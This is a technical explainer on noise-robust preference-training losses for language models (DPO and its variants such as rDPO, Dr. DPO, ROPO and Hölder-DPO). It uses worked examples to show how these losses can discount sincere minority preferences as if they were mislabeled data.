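# When noise-robust preference training mistakes genuine disagreement for mislabeled data

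## Preference pairs, mislabels and hidden context

In preference training, a late stage of building a language model, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then adjust the model to favor responses like the marked ones. Some marks are mistakes, so researchers have designed noise-robust losses, which are training objectives that limit the effect of mistaken marks. Many of these losses reduce the influence of any example to which the model assigns a low probability. Sincere but unusual preferences also produce low-probability examples, so these losses reduce their influence too.

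A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as better. In one pair from the MultiPref dataset, the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response gives a numbered list of factors to consider, in 356 words, while the other answers in 53 words that it depends on the individual. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) uses this pair as an example of annotators disagreeing over length.

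Three hypothetical annotators compare the two responses. Ana and Ben both read carefully, but Ana picks the long one because someone choosing a gift wants the considerations laid out, while Ben considers the list padding and picks the short one. Cleo agrees with Ana but picks the short one by mistake.

| Annotator | Actually prefers | Stored as chosen | Stored as rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | long | long | short |
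| Ben | short | short | long |
| Cleo | long | short | long |

Ben's record and Cleo's record are identical. The second column tells them apart, but it exists only in this table. In Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a common open-source training tool, a basic text record has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with no field for who chose or why. Collecting more of these records doesn't help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot separate lasting disagreement from random variation or concealed indifference. Aggregation can make things worse. A majority vote over the three records picks the short response two to one, although two of the three annotators prefer the long one.

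### What one pair does to the model

To see why it matters whether a record came from Ben or from Cleo, one has to know what a single pair does during training. Most methods start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score $r$ and makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the difference between two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

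Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Each response has one score, the same for everybody. If the long necklace answer leads by 1, the formula predicts that 27% of labels will favor the short one. It models those labels as chance variation around a shared ranking, with no separate term for Ben's opinion.

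The older way to use this formula, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the labels, then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from a frozen starting copy, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO for short, rests on a known result: the language model $\pi$ that best trades reward against drift has the form

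$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of drifting and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward quantity here is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs nothing except that difference. What remains is the implicit margin. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ it is

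$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

and the DPO loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$. The margin is positive when training has moved the model toward the chosen response more than toward the rejected one, and $\sigma(m)$ is the probability the model gives to the label.

The gradient of this loss, which determines how the pair changes the model, is

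$$-\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket sets the direction of the update, which makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the pair's weight. Since $\sigma(-m) = 1 - \sigma(m)$, this weight is one minus the model's probability for the label. Training begins with the model equal to its reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight one half. Later the weights spread out. A label with probability 95% has a weight of 0.05, while a label with probability 5% has a weight of 0.95, nineteen times as much. Rafailov and colleagues intended this weighting and found that the language model could degenerate without it.

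If an improbable label is a mistake, however, DPO gives that mistake the most weight. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warned in *ROPO* that this weighting may amplify noise. The share of bad labels may also be large. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that more than 25% of the feedback in one widely used dataset is inconsistent.

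DPO is still in everyday use. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) calls it a standard objective for training on a fixed dataset, and the developers of the open model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) applied it. They had another language model score the responses, so preference labels no longer always come directly from people. If the scoring model learned from pooled human preferences, I would guess that this moves the difficulty more than it removes it.

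### Mislabels and genuine disagreement

A mislabel is a label that does not match the annotator's own preference under the task as given. Examples are Cleo's click and the label of someone who misread the prompt or mixed up which response was on the left. Genuine disagreement occurs when annotators give opposite labels and each correctly reports their own preference, as Ana and Ben do.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, draw a similar distinction between noise and signal. They define noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, and they attribute it to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain errors. Signal is disagreement that arises because the task makes people draw on their beliefs and experience. Their definition of noise works well for counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document, which has one right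 answer. It works less well for the necklace, which has no true label to hide. Cleo still made a mistake there, because the click didn't match Cleo's own preference, and a label can be judged by that standard even when the item has no correct answer. Kraus and Kroll also stress that subjective tasks contain both noise and signal, so an odd label on a subjective question may still be a mistake.

Two kinds of cases are hard to classify as either mislabels or genuine disagreement. In the first, the guidelines ask for the "more helpful" response, and one annotator takes this to mean thorough while another takes it to mean quick to use. Kraus and Kroll would attribute the resulting split to unclear guidelines and count it as noise. Under the definitions here, it is genuine disagreement as long as the instructions allow both readings, because each annotator did the task as given and reported the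 result faithfully. In the second, an annotator prefers a response without noticing that it contains a false statement. The label matches the preference the annotator formed, but the annotator might withdraw it after a second look. Whether this counts as a misreading or a preference depends on how much checking the task required, and no definition will settle every case.

### Hidden context

The information missing from Ben's record is an example of hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects the labels but is not an input to the model that learns from them. In the paper's hypothetical opening example, a company builds an assistant to guide high school students through college admissions and asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Some responses include information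 about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms low-income students, who depend on such advice to learn how they could afford college.

Nobody in this example mislabels anything. The hidden context is income, which affects the labels, but the model receives only prompts and responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that perhaps 80% of users are high-income. Suppose 100 users label the same two responses, and all 80 high-income users vote against the grant information while all 20 low-income users vote for it. DPO's loss on these records is lowest where the model gives the majority's label a probability of 0.8, which is a margin of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. At that point each majority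 record has weight 0.2 and each minority record has weight 0.8. The total pull is 80 × 0.2 = 16 in one direction and 20 × 0.8 = 16 in the other, so the model stops changing.

If all 100 users instead preferred the other content but 20 of them clicked the wrong button, the records, the margin and the balance of 16 against 16 would be the same. The heavy weight on the improbable records would then be harmful, and a robust loss ought to correct it. In the original example, that same weight is the only thing that keeps the low-income students' view from counting for even less.

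Siththaranjan and colleagues list four sources of hidden context:

- Partial observability: the annotator can see something that the learning system cannot. Preferences might vary with the day of the week, for instance, while the model ignores the date.
- Multiple objectives: developers combine labels that annotators gave under different criteria. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has one part in which people compared responses for helpfulness and another in which they compared them for harmlessness, and once somebody merges the parts, the criterion behind each label is hidden.
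- A population with diverse preferences: here the hidden variable is the annotator's identity, as in the Pell Grant example.
- Irrational and noisy decisions: a person has a stable underlying preference but judges each response with some random error, and that error is the hidden variable.

Because the last item on the list is random error, hidden context covers mistakes like Cleo's slip as well as genuine disagreement like Ben's taste. A developer who finds that hidden context affected a label therefore still doesn't know whether to keep the label. Standard training merges all of it into one score per response, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does so, in effect, by a voting rule called the Borda count.

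### Pluralistic alignment

One score per response would be fine if the goal were a single averaged preference. Pluralistic alignment instead aims for AI systems that reflect or serve differing human values. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that fitting the average treats human variation as noise, and set out three forms a pluralistic model could take. A 2026 review, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, still uses the same three.

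An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the "Overton window" in political science, the set of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The admissions assistant would describe the Pell Grant alongside other ways to pay for college. This approach suits advice, but someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

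A steerable model answers faithfully from a given perspective, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought. For example, it would tell a student who mentions a low family income about the grant, but might not tell others. The 2026 review cautions that a model can change its output when given a perspective without representing that perspective faithfully. Developers also have to choose which perspectives to allow, and broad group labels encourage stereotypes.

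A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. That is an odd goal for the admissions assistant, which would then leave out the grant in most conversations because most customers are rich. It makes more sense for simulating survey responses. DPO serves this form of pluralism worst, even without a robust loss. In the 80-to-20 example, the model's probability for the majority's label came out at exactly 0.8, but this is the probability that a labeler would choose the majority's response, not that the model would produce it. By the definition of the margin, training multiplies the odds of producing that response by $e^{m/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, that is four to the tenth power, or about a million. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard alignment procedures reduce distributional pluralism.

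All three forms need training to preserve the minority's labels in some way, and much of the work on noisy labels doesn't allow for this. Liang and colleagues attribute label noise to cognitive bias among different annotators, then model it as random flips of a correct label. Cho and colleagues classify each pair as clean, flipped or tied, so a sincere minority label can count as flipped, and their loss then trains the model toward the opposite choice. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, goes further and includes noisy labels in a wider class of "minority preferences", whose negative influence its method is meant to correct. When a loss discounts a pair because the model assigns the label a low probability, is that label more likely to be Cleo's or Ben's? What would developers have to collect, or change in training, to remove the one and keep the other?

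## How robust losses discount the pairs a model finds improbable

No loss can distinguish Ben's record from Cleo's, so it can only separate records by $p = \sigma(m)$, the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded label. Each loss below replaces DPO's weight, $1-p$, with a different function of $p$, and the shape of that function determines how much weight a sincere minority's labels get.

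### Correcting for an assumed flip rate

One approach starts from a flip rate $c$, the share of labels that the developer assumes someone reversed by mistake. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, uses label smoothing, which means adding a small part of the loss for the opposite label:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-c)\log p - c\log(1-p)$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit this loss to Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO. Differentiating it gives each pair the weight $1-p-c$, which is DPO's weight minus $c$. With $c=0.1$, a label with a probability of 10% has a weight of 0.8, only slightly less than the 0.9 DPO would give it. The change matters more for labels the model finds probable, because the weight turns negative above 90% and training then lowers the label's probability. cDPO therefore mostly keeps the model from becoming very confident about any label.

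That may explain why cDPO helps so little. Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback Binarized, a dialogue dataset, and trained the language model Mistral-7B on the result. Responses from the model trained with cDPO beat those of a reference model 59% of the time, compared with 83% for plain DPO.

Chowdhury and colleagues object to cDPO on other grounds. If flips happen at random, the average cDPO loss over those flips differs from the DPO loss on the true labels. Their alternative, rDPO, changes a sign and rescales:

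$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-c)\log p + c\log(1-p)}{1-2c}$$

Let $L$ be the DPO loss for the true label and $L'$ the DPO loss for the opposite one. With probability $1-c$ the recorded label is correct, and the numerator is $(1-c)L - cL'$. With probability $c$ the recorded label is reversed, and the numerator is $(1-c)L' - cL$. Averaging the two numerators, weighted by their probabilities, cancels the $L'$ terms and leaves $(1-2c)L$. Dividing by $1-2c$ gives $L$, so training on the noisy labels is, on average, the same as DPO on the clean ones.

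Surprisingly, rDPO does not discount improbable pairs at all. Its weight works out to

$$(1-p) + \frac{c}{1-2c}$$

which is DPO's weight plus a constant. With $c=0.1$ the constant is 0.125, and a label with a probability of 10% goes up from 0.9 to 1.025. The correction works through sheer numbers: every record gets the same extra push toward its own label, and most records side with the majority.

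The proof assumes that the flip rate is known, below one half, and the same for every pair. In practice Chowdhury and colleagues choose this rate, $c$, by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Liang and colleagues note that rDPO tolerates noise only if the chosen $c$ exactly equals the true rate, which nobody knows. Even with the right value, the guarantee weakens as flips become more common. For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the trained model's shortfall that grows with $1/(1-2c)$, which is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10% and 5 at 40%.

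### Favoring the pairs a model already fits

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, do without a flip rate. Their loss, Dr. DPO, averages a power of $p$ over the dataset and takes the logarithm afterwards:

$$L_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\, \operatorname{mean}\big(p^{1/\beta'}\big)$$

The gradient multiplies DPO's weight $1-p$ by an extra factor, $p^{1/\beta'}$ divided by its average over the data. Pairs the model already fits get a factor above one, and improbable pairs get a factor below one. The setting $\beta'$ controls how much these factors differ.

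Wu and colleagues give a toy example of two pairs with log-probabilities of −0.1 and −1.0, or probabilities of about 90% and 37%. At $\beta'=0.1$, the extra factor is about 2.0 for the more probable label and 0.0 for the other. A label with a probability of 37% is not unusual where tastes differ, but at this setting it contributes almost nothing to training. At the recommended default, $\beta'=1$, the factors are milder, at 1.42 and 0.58. Wu and colleagues describe $\beta'=0.5$ as a conservative setting and $\beta'=2$ as a risk-tolerant one.

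Dr. DPO is named after distributionally robust optimization, which normally means training against the worst case among datasets close to the observed one. Wu and colleagues describe their method in those terms too, but their formula uses the nearby reweighting under which the labels are *most* probable, which is the favorable case. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) has a misleadingly similar name, but its method guards against unfavorable shifts in whose preferences count.

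Dr. DPO works well on data with artificial errors. Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's HH data after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to 40% of pairs, which were chosen at random. They measured preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the recorded choice higher.

| Method | Accuracy, no added swaps | Accuracy, 40% swapped |
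|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO also did better when no labels had been swapped, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the original data contain label noise. The data probably do, but preference accuracy is a poor way to tell noise from disagreement, because it measures only which response has the higher score. If annotators split 70 to 30 on a pair, a model that gives the majority's choice a probability of 70% and a model that gives it 99% have the same accuracy, and always siding with the majority gives the best achievable accuracy. A loss could therefore gain accuracy on unmodified data by ignoring either mistakes or minority preferences. Some of the apparent noise may also come from the two criteria merged in the HH data.

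ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds a second term to the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big[-\log p + \alpha(1-p)\big]$$

The resulting weight is $\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}(1-p)(1+\alpha p)$. With $\alpha = 14$, as in the main experiments, the weight peaks at 1 when $p$ is about 0.46 and falls toward 0.25 as $p$ goes to zero, so even a very improbable label keeps about a quarter of the maximum weight.

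Ben's choice of the short necklace answer over the long one may not stay in the dataset, though. ROPO alternates training with filtering, and each filtering step drops the pairs with the highest loss, normally a fifth of the dataset. For each dropped prompt, the model writes new responses, and ROPO adds a pair that ranks one of the two original responses above a new one. Liang and colleagues introduced this step to avoid losing important prompts along with bad labels. It restores the prompt but not Ben's choice between the two original answers.

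In an experiment that trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, 60% of the pairs in the fifth with the highest ROPO loss had artificially flipped labels. The other 40% still had their original labels. The share of flipped pairs was about 34% when ranking by DPO's loss, so ROPO is much better at detecting artificial flips.

Liang and colleagues prove that the added term, used alone, pushes the model's probability to 1 for whichever response most annotators prefer. They keep the DPO term partly because its softer probabilities could avoid "discrimination against minorities". They also found that a smaller $\alpha$ worked better for dialogue and a larger one for summarization, which they explain by saying that summarization is more objective and that diverse answers are valuable in dialogue. If they are right, the best strength for a robust loss depends on how subjective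 the task is. We would expect this if some of the "noise" in dialogue data reflects differences in taste.

### Influence functions and redescending losses

Robust statistics offers a standard way to compare such losses. Train a model on clean data and call its parameters $\theta^*$. Then replace a small share $\epsilon$ of the data with mislabeled pairs, train again, and call the result $\theta^*(\epsilon)$. The influence function is the rate at which the parameters start to move as $\epsilon$ rises from zero:

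$$\text{IF} = \left|\frac{\partial \theta^*(\epsilon)}{\partial \epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}$$

Fujisawa and colleagues derive it for DPO and several variants. For most of them, it equals the average gradient of the mislabeled pairs multiplied by a factor that does not depend on those pairs. Each gradient is a weight times a direction, so the result depends on how the weight behaves as $p$ approaches zero.

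In some losses, the weight on a pair grows without limit as the model assigns its label a lower probability. IPO, a relative of DPO that uses squared error, is one example, so a sufficiently improbable mislabel can move the model arbitrarily far. In other losses the weight levels off: DPO's approaches 1, cDPO's approaches $1-c$, and rDPO's approaches $(1-c)/(1-2c)$. (Fujisawa and colleagues print the cDPO loss with a minus sign where Chowdhury and colleagues have a plus, but the limit is the same.) In a third kind, which statisticians call redescending, the weight rises and then falls back to zero, so an extremely improbable label has almost no effect on what the model learns.

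Hölder-DPO, which Fujisawa and colleagues designed to have this property, takes its name from the Hölder divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. DPO amounts to minimizing one such measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is very sensitive to outliers. Hölder-DPO substitutes the density power divergence, which is less so. The influence of a pair is then proportional to

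$$p^\gamma(1-p)$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive setting with a default of 2. The additional factor $p^\gamma$ is what brings the influence back to zero.

| Loss | Weight | p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 | p near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $1-p$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| cDPO, c = 0.1 | $1-p-c$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| rDPO, c = 0.1 | $1-p+0.125$ | 0.625 | 0.825 | 1.025 | 1.125 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | see above | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
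| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | $p(1-p)$, before averaging | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | $p^2(1-p)$ | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.009 | 0 |

Comparisons are useful mainly within a row, because changing the learning rate rescales the whole row. A label with a probability of 10% has almost twice the influence of a label with a probability of 50% under DPO, but about one fourteenth of its influence under Hölder-DPO. Hölder-DPO gives the most influence to labels with a probability of two thirds, which the model already moderately favors.

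The zero in Dr. DPO's row contradicts Fujisawa and colleagues, who state that no earlier method is redescending. Their proof for Dr. DPO seems to go wrong at the averaging step. It divides the weight of each mislabeled pair by the average over the mislabeled pairs only, so those weights average to one no matter how improbable the pairs are. The loss of Wu and colleagues divides by the average over the whole dataset. If most of the data are clean, that average stays well above zero while the weight of a mislabeled pair approaches zero as the pair becomes less probable. In training, the average runs over a small batch, which weakens the effect. In a batch of one pair, the weight and the average cancel, and Dr. DPO becomes DPO.

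### Seventy labels against thirty

An influence function describes the effect of a few bad labels on a model that otherwise fits its data. A split population is a different situation, and none of these papers works through one, but their formulas are enough to do it. Suppose many annotators label the same pair, 70% of them prefer response A, 30% prefer response B, and nobody makes a mistake. Write $P$ for the model's probability that an annotator prefers A. A vote for A then has $p=P$, and a vote for B has $p=1-P$. Training stops where both camps pull equally hard, which for a weight function $w$ means

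$$0.7\, w(P) = 0.3\, w(1-P)$$

Solving this for each loss, or minimizing the loss directly where no such point exists, gives very different answers:

| Loss and setting | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.70 |
| cDPO, c = 0.1 | 0.66 |
| rDPO, c = 0.1 | 0.75 |
| rDPO, c = 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.845 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 (default) | 1.00 |
| ROPO, α = 14, before filtering | 0.95 |
| Hölder-DPO's empirical objective, γ = 2 (default) | 1.00 |
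| Hölder-DPO's empirical objective, γ = 1 | 0.70 |
| Exact density power divergence, any γ | 0.70 |

For DPO, the condition is $0.7(1-P) = 0.3P$, so $P = 0.70$. The solution is $P = 0.7-0.4c$ for cDPO and $P = (0.7-c)/(1-2c)$ for rDPO.

cDPO and rDPO both assume that 10% of labels are flipped, but they adjust the observed preference rate in opposite directions. Suppose that 75% of annotators really prefer A and that one label in ten is flipped. A will then be recorded as the preferred response $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 70\%$ of the time. rDPO reverses this arithmetic and recovers 75%. cDPO in effect applies the flips a second time, which gives $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 66\%$.

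At $c=0.3$, rDPO fits a unanimous preference for A, because a unanimous population with 30% of its labels flipped would also produce a 70/30 record. A developer who sees that 30% of labels go against the majority and enters 0.3 as the flip rate has therefore assumed that the minority does not exist. At any higher value of $c$, the loss has no minimum, and the model's confidence in A grows for as long as training continues.

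The $P$ that minimizes Dr. DPO's loss depends on $\beta'$. When $\beta'$ is above 1, the optimal odds are $(7/3)^{\beta'/(\beta'-1)}$. At $\beta'=2$ they are 49 to 9, so $P = 49/58$, or about 0.845. At $\beta'=1$, minimizing the loss maximizes the average probability, $0.7P + 0.3(1-P)$, which is largest at $P=1$. The setting that Wu and colleagues call risk-tolerant therefore exaggerates the majority's share, and their default, $\beta'=1$, gives the minority preference zero probability.

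With ROPO, $P$ is about 0.91 at $\alpha=6$, 0.95 at $\alpha=14$ and 0.98 at $\alpha=30$ before any filtering. Out of 100 labels, the filter would then drop the 20 with the highest loss, all of them votes for B. That would leave 70 votes for A and 10 for B, and the loss would settle near 0.99.

Hölder-DPO needs a closer look. The objective that Fujisawa and colleagues actually minimize, over $N$ recorded labels with probabilities $p_i$, is

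$$-\frac{1+\gamma}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N p_i^{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N p_i^{1+\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=2$ each label contributes $-s(p)$, where $s(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$. This polynomial rises from 0 to 1 as $p$ does, and $s(p)+s(1-p)=1$. The average over the 70/30 labels is therefore

$$-0.7\,s(P) - 0.3\,\big(1-s(P)\big) = -0.3 - 0.4\,s(P)$$

which is lowest at $P=1$. Nothing here depends on the number 70. A majority of 51% would leave a smaller coefficient in front of $s(P)$, but the minimum would still be at 1.

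At $\gamma=1$ each label contributes $-2p+p^2 = (1-p)^2-1$, which is the squared error of the model's prediction minus 1. Predicting the true share, 0.70, minimizes squared error.

The weights explain the jump. The gradient of this objective weights a pair by $p^\gamma(1-p)^2$, which has one more factor of $1-p$ than the influence formula because the second sum also runs over the recorded labels. At $\gamma=2$ the weight is $p^2(1-p)^2$, which is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. A vote for A and a vote for B therefore always have equal weight, and seventy votes outweigh thirty at every value of $P$. Dr. DPO at its default and ROPO's added term both have the weight $p(1-p)$, which has the same symmetry and gives the same result. DPO keeps the split because votes for a side gain weight as the model assigns that side less probability, until the two sides balance.

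A redescending loss can also fit a probability that matches the actual split in the labels. At $\gamma=1$, a label to which the model assigns probability $p$ has weight $p(1-p)^2$. This weight falls to zero as $p$ approaches zero, but when 70% of labels favor one response, the model's fitted probability for that response is still 0.70.

The density power divergence in its exact form preserves the split at every $\gamma$. Summed over the two possible labels of the pair, it is, up to a constant,

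$$-(1+\gamma)\big[0.7P^\gamma + 0.3(1-P)^\gamma\big] + \gamma\big[P^{1+\gamma} + (1-P)^{1+\gamma}\big]$$

At $\gamma=2$ the loss has derivative $6(P-0.7)$, so its minimum is at 0.70. The second bracket penalizes confidence, giving both labels full weight regardless of how many annotators chose each. Fujisawa and colleagues replace this bracket with an average over the recorded labels, which multiplies the penalty on confidence in A by 0.7 and the penalty on confidence in B by 0.3. They do so because the exact term is an integral over all possible data, which is generally intractable. They call the approximation coarse and leave better ones to future work. For the label alone, the exact term is a sum of only two terms, both of which can be computed from $p$.

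A robust loss, even a redescending one, does not always erase a 70/30 split. Whether it does depends on the approximation and on a setting that developers usually leave at its default.

The defaults make sense when the dissenting labels are errors. Fujisawa and colleagues had GPT2-large write continuations of film reviews, treated a sentiment classifier's scores as the true preferences, and discarded every pair whose two scores were within 0.1 of each other. They then flipped 40% of the labels. The average reward was 0.898 at $\gamma=1$, 0.942 at $\gamma=2$ and 0.956 at $\gamma=6$. Every label in that dataset that contradicted the classifier was an error, but $\gamma=1$ tends to preserve such errors as if they were a 60/40 split of opinion, so it protects Cleo's slip as well as Ben's disagreement.

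### One label per pair

The one-pair calculation assumes the margin can move all the way to the value that minimizes the loss. Real training ends after a few passes over the data, so a value of 1.00 indicates the direction of training more than its end point. The calculation also averages all the labels together, which for Dr. DPO is more than a batch would normally contain. Finally, it understates the effect on users. With $\beta=0.1$, a $P$ of 0.70 multiplies the odds of producing A over B by about 4,800, while a $P$ of 0.845 multiplies them by about 23 million.

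The most serious gap is that most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they don't show a 70/30 split on any pair. If DPO trained on one such pair alone, it would raise the label's probability toward 1, whether the label came from Ana, Ben or Cleo. Shared parameters limit this effect, because training on one pair also changes the model's scores on similar pairs. The probability of Ben's label is therefore largely a prediction based on what other people chose on similar pairs.

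Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labeled pairs, each with one long and one short response. Annotators choose the long response on 950 ordinary prompts and the short one on 50 prompts that ask for a condolence message. Under DPO, a model that has so far learned only that longer is better will give the long response a probability of 95% on every prompt. Each condolence label then has $p=0.05$ and a weight of 0.95, while each ordinary label has a weight of 0.05. Both groups total 47.5, so the condolence pairs supply half of the total weight and strongly push the model to learn how those prompts differ.

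Under Hölder-DPO's empirical objective at $\gamma=2$, all 1,000 labels have the same weight at this point, so the exceptions supply 5% of the total. The model may still learn the exception, since few ordinary labels conflict with a rule that applies only to condolences. But the training signal for it is much weaker than under DPO, and it weakens further as the model becomes more certain of the general rule. DPO gives more weight to a label the model fits badly until the fit improves, whereas a redescending loss gives it less weight, which worsens the fit and lowers the weight again.

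The annotators in this example all agree about condolences, and their labels look like noise only because such prompts are rare. A preference that is common within one culture but rare in the dataset looks like noise for the same reason.

The model can identify from the prompt which pairs ask for condolences. If the 50 labels came instead from annotators who prefer short answers to everything, the difference would depend on hidden context, and no amount of training on prompts and responses could isolate it. DPO would then assign 95% probability to the majority's preference and 5% to the minority's, whereas the symmetric weights of Hölder-DPO and Dr. DPO at their defaults would reduce the minority's share to zero.

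Newer methods change the unit of weighting but still treat disagreement as noise. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) object that existing losses treat every part of a response as equally reliable, and they assign weights to single tokens, the word fragments from which models build text. Their method suppresses positions where the rejected response's token is unusually probable compared with the chosen response's. They list both annotator disagreement and labeling errors as sources of noise. In one of their two noise models, a ground-truth reward determines which response is better, annotators choose the better response with a probability that depends on how much higher its reward is, and every choice of the other response counts as a flip. That model would classify all thirty votes for B in the pair above as flips.

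## How a minority view comes to be counted as contamination

The losses in the previous section reduce the weight of dissenting labels. Hölder-DPO, from Fujisawa and colleagues, also lets developers delete them. After training, it estimates what share of the dataset is mislabeled and lists the suspected pairs. Whether Ben's label is on that list depends on what Fujisawa and colleagues assume about where labels come from.

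### Clean labels and flipped labels

Their contamination model treats a dataset as a mixture of two sources:

$$\tilde p(s) = (1-\epsilon)\,p_{\text{clean}}(s) + \epsilon\,p_{\text{flip}}(s), \qquad 0 \le \epsilon < \tfrac12$$

Here $s$ is a preference pair with its label. The first source produces clean pairs, and the second produces flipped pairs, in which the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. The contamination ratio $\epsilon$ is the share of flipped pairs. There is no third source for people with different tastes, so Ben's vote for the short necklace answer has to count as either clean or flipped.

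So far this need not hurt Ben. The clean source could itself be divided, with 70% of labels for response A and 30% for response B, and sincere votes for B would then be clean. A second assumption makes that reading hard to keep. Fujisawa and colleagues suppose that some version of the model matches the clean source exactly, and that near this version

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{flip}}\big[p^{\gamma}\big] \approx 0$$

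where $p$ is again the model's probability for the recorded label and $\gamma$ is the setting of the loss. In words, a correct model gives flipped pairs almost no probability. They call this tail contamination. It allows them to count the flips without a set of labels known to be clean, even when flips are common.

A sincere 70/30 split between A and B violates the assumption. A correct model gives each vote for A a probability of 0.70 and each vote for B a probability of 0.30. At the default $\gamma=2$, $p^\gamma$ is then 0.49 for a vote for A and 0.09 for a vote for B, so the supposed contamination scores almost a fifth as high as the clean labels. Real slips on this pair fit the assumption even less well. An annotator who prefers A slips by voting for B, which the model gives a probability of 0.30, while one who prefers B slips by voting for A, which it gives 0.70. Averaged over random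 slips, $p^2$ is $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$, more than half the average of 0.37 for correct labels.

We can make the assumption hold by defining the clean source as unanimous for A. A correct model then gives B almost no probability, and all thirty votes for B are contamination by definition. So for a contested pair, the assumption holds only if someone has already decided that the pair has a right answer.

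### From probabilities to a list of suspects

The detection procedure has three steps:

1. Train the model on the whole dataset with the Hölder-DPO loss.
2. Estimate the contamination ratio from the probabilities that the trained model gives to the recorded labels.
3. Sort the labels by probability and list the lowest ones, as many as the estimate calls for.

The second step uses an idea from robust statistics called model extension. If the loss really ignores flipped pairs, the model only has to fit the clean part of the mixture, $(1-\epsilon)\,p_{\text{clean}}$, which sums to $1-\epsilon$ instead of 1. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model's distribution by a free scale $\xi$ and solve for the best value, which should be close to $1-\epsilon$. Their formula simplifies to

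$$\hat\epsilon = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{mean}(p)\,\operatorname{mean}(p^{\gamma})}{\operatorname{mean}(p^{1+\gamma})}$$

(The paper gives the estimate as the smaller of this quantity and zero, presumably a slip for the larger.)

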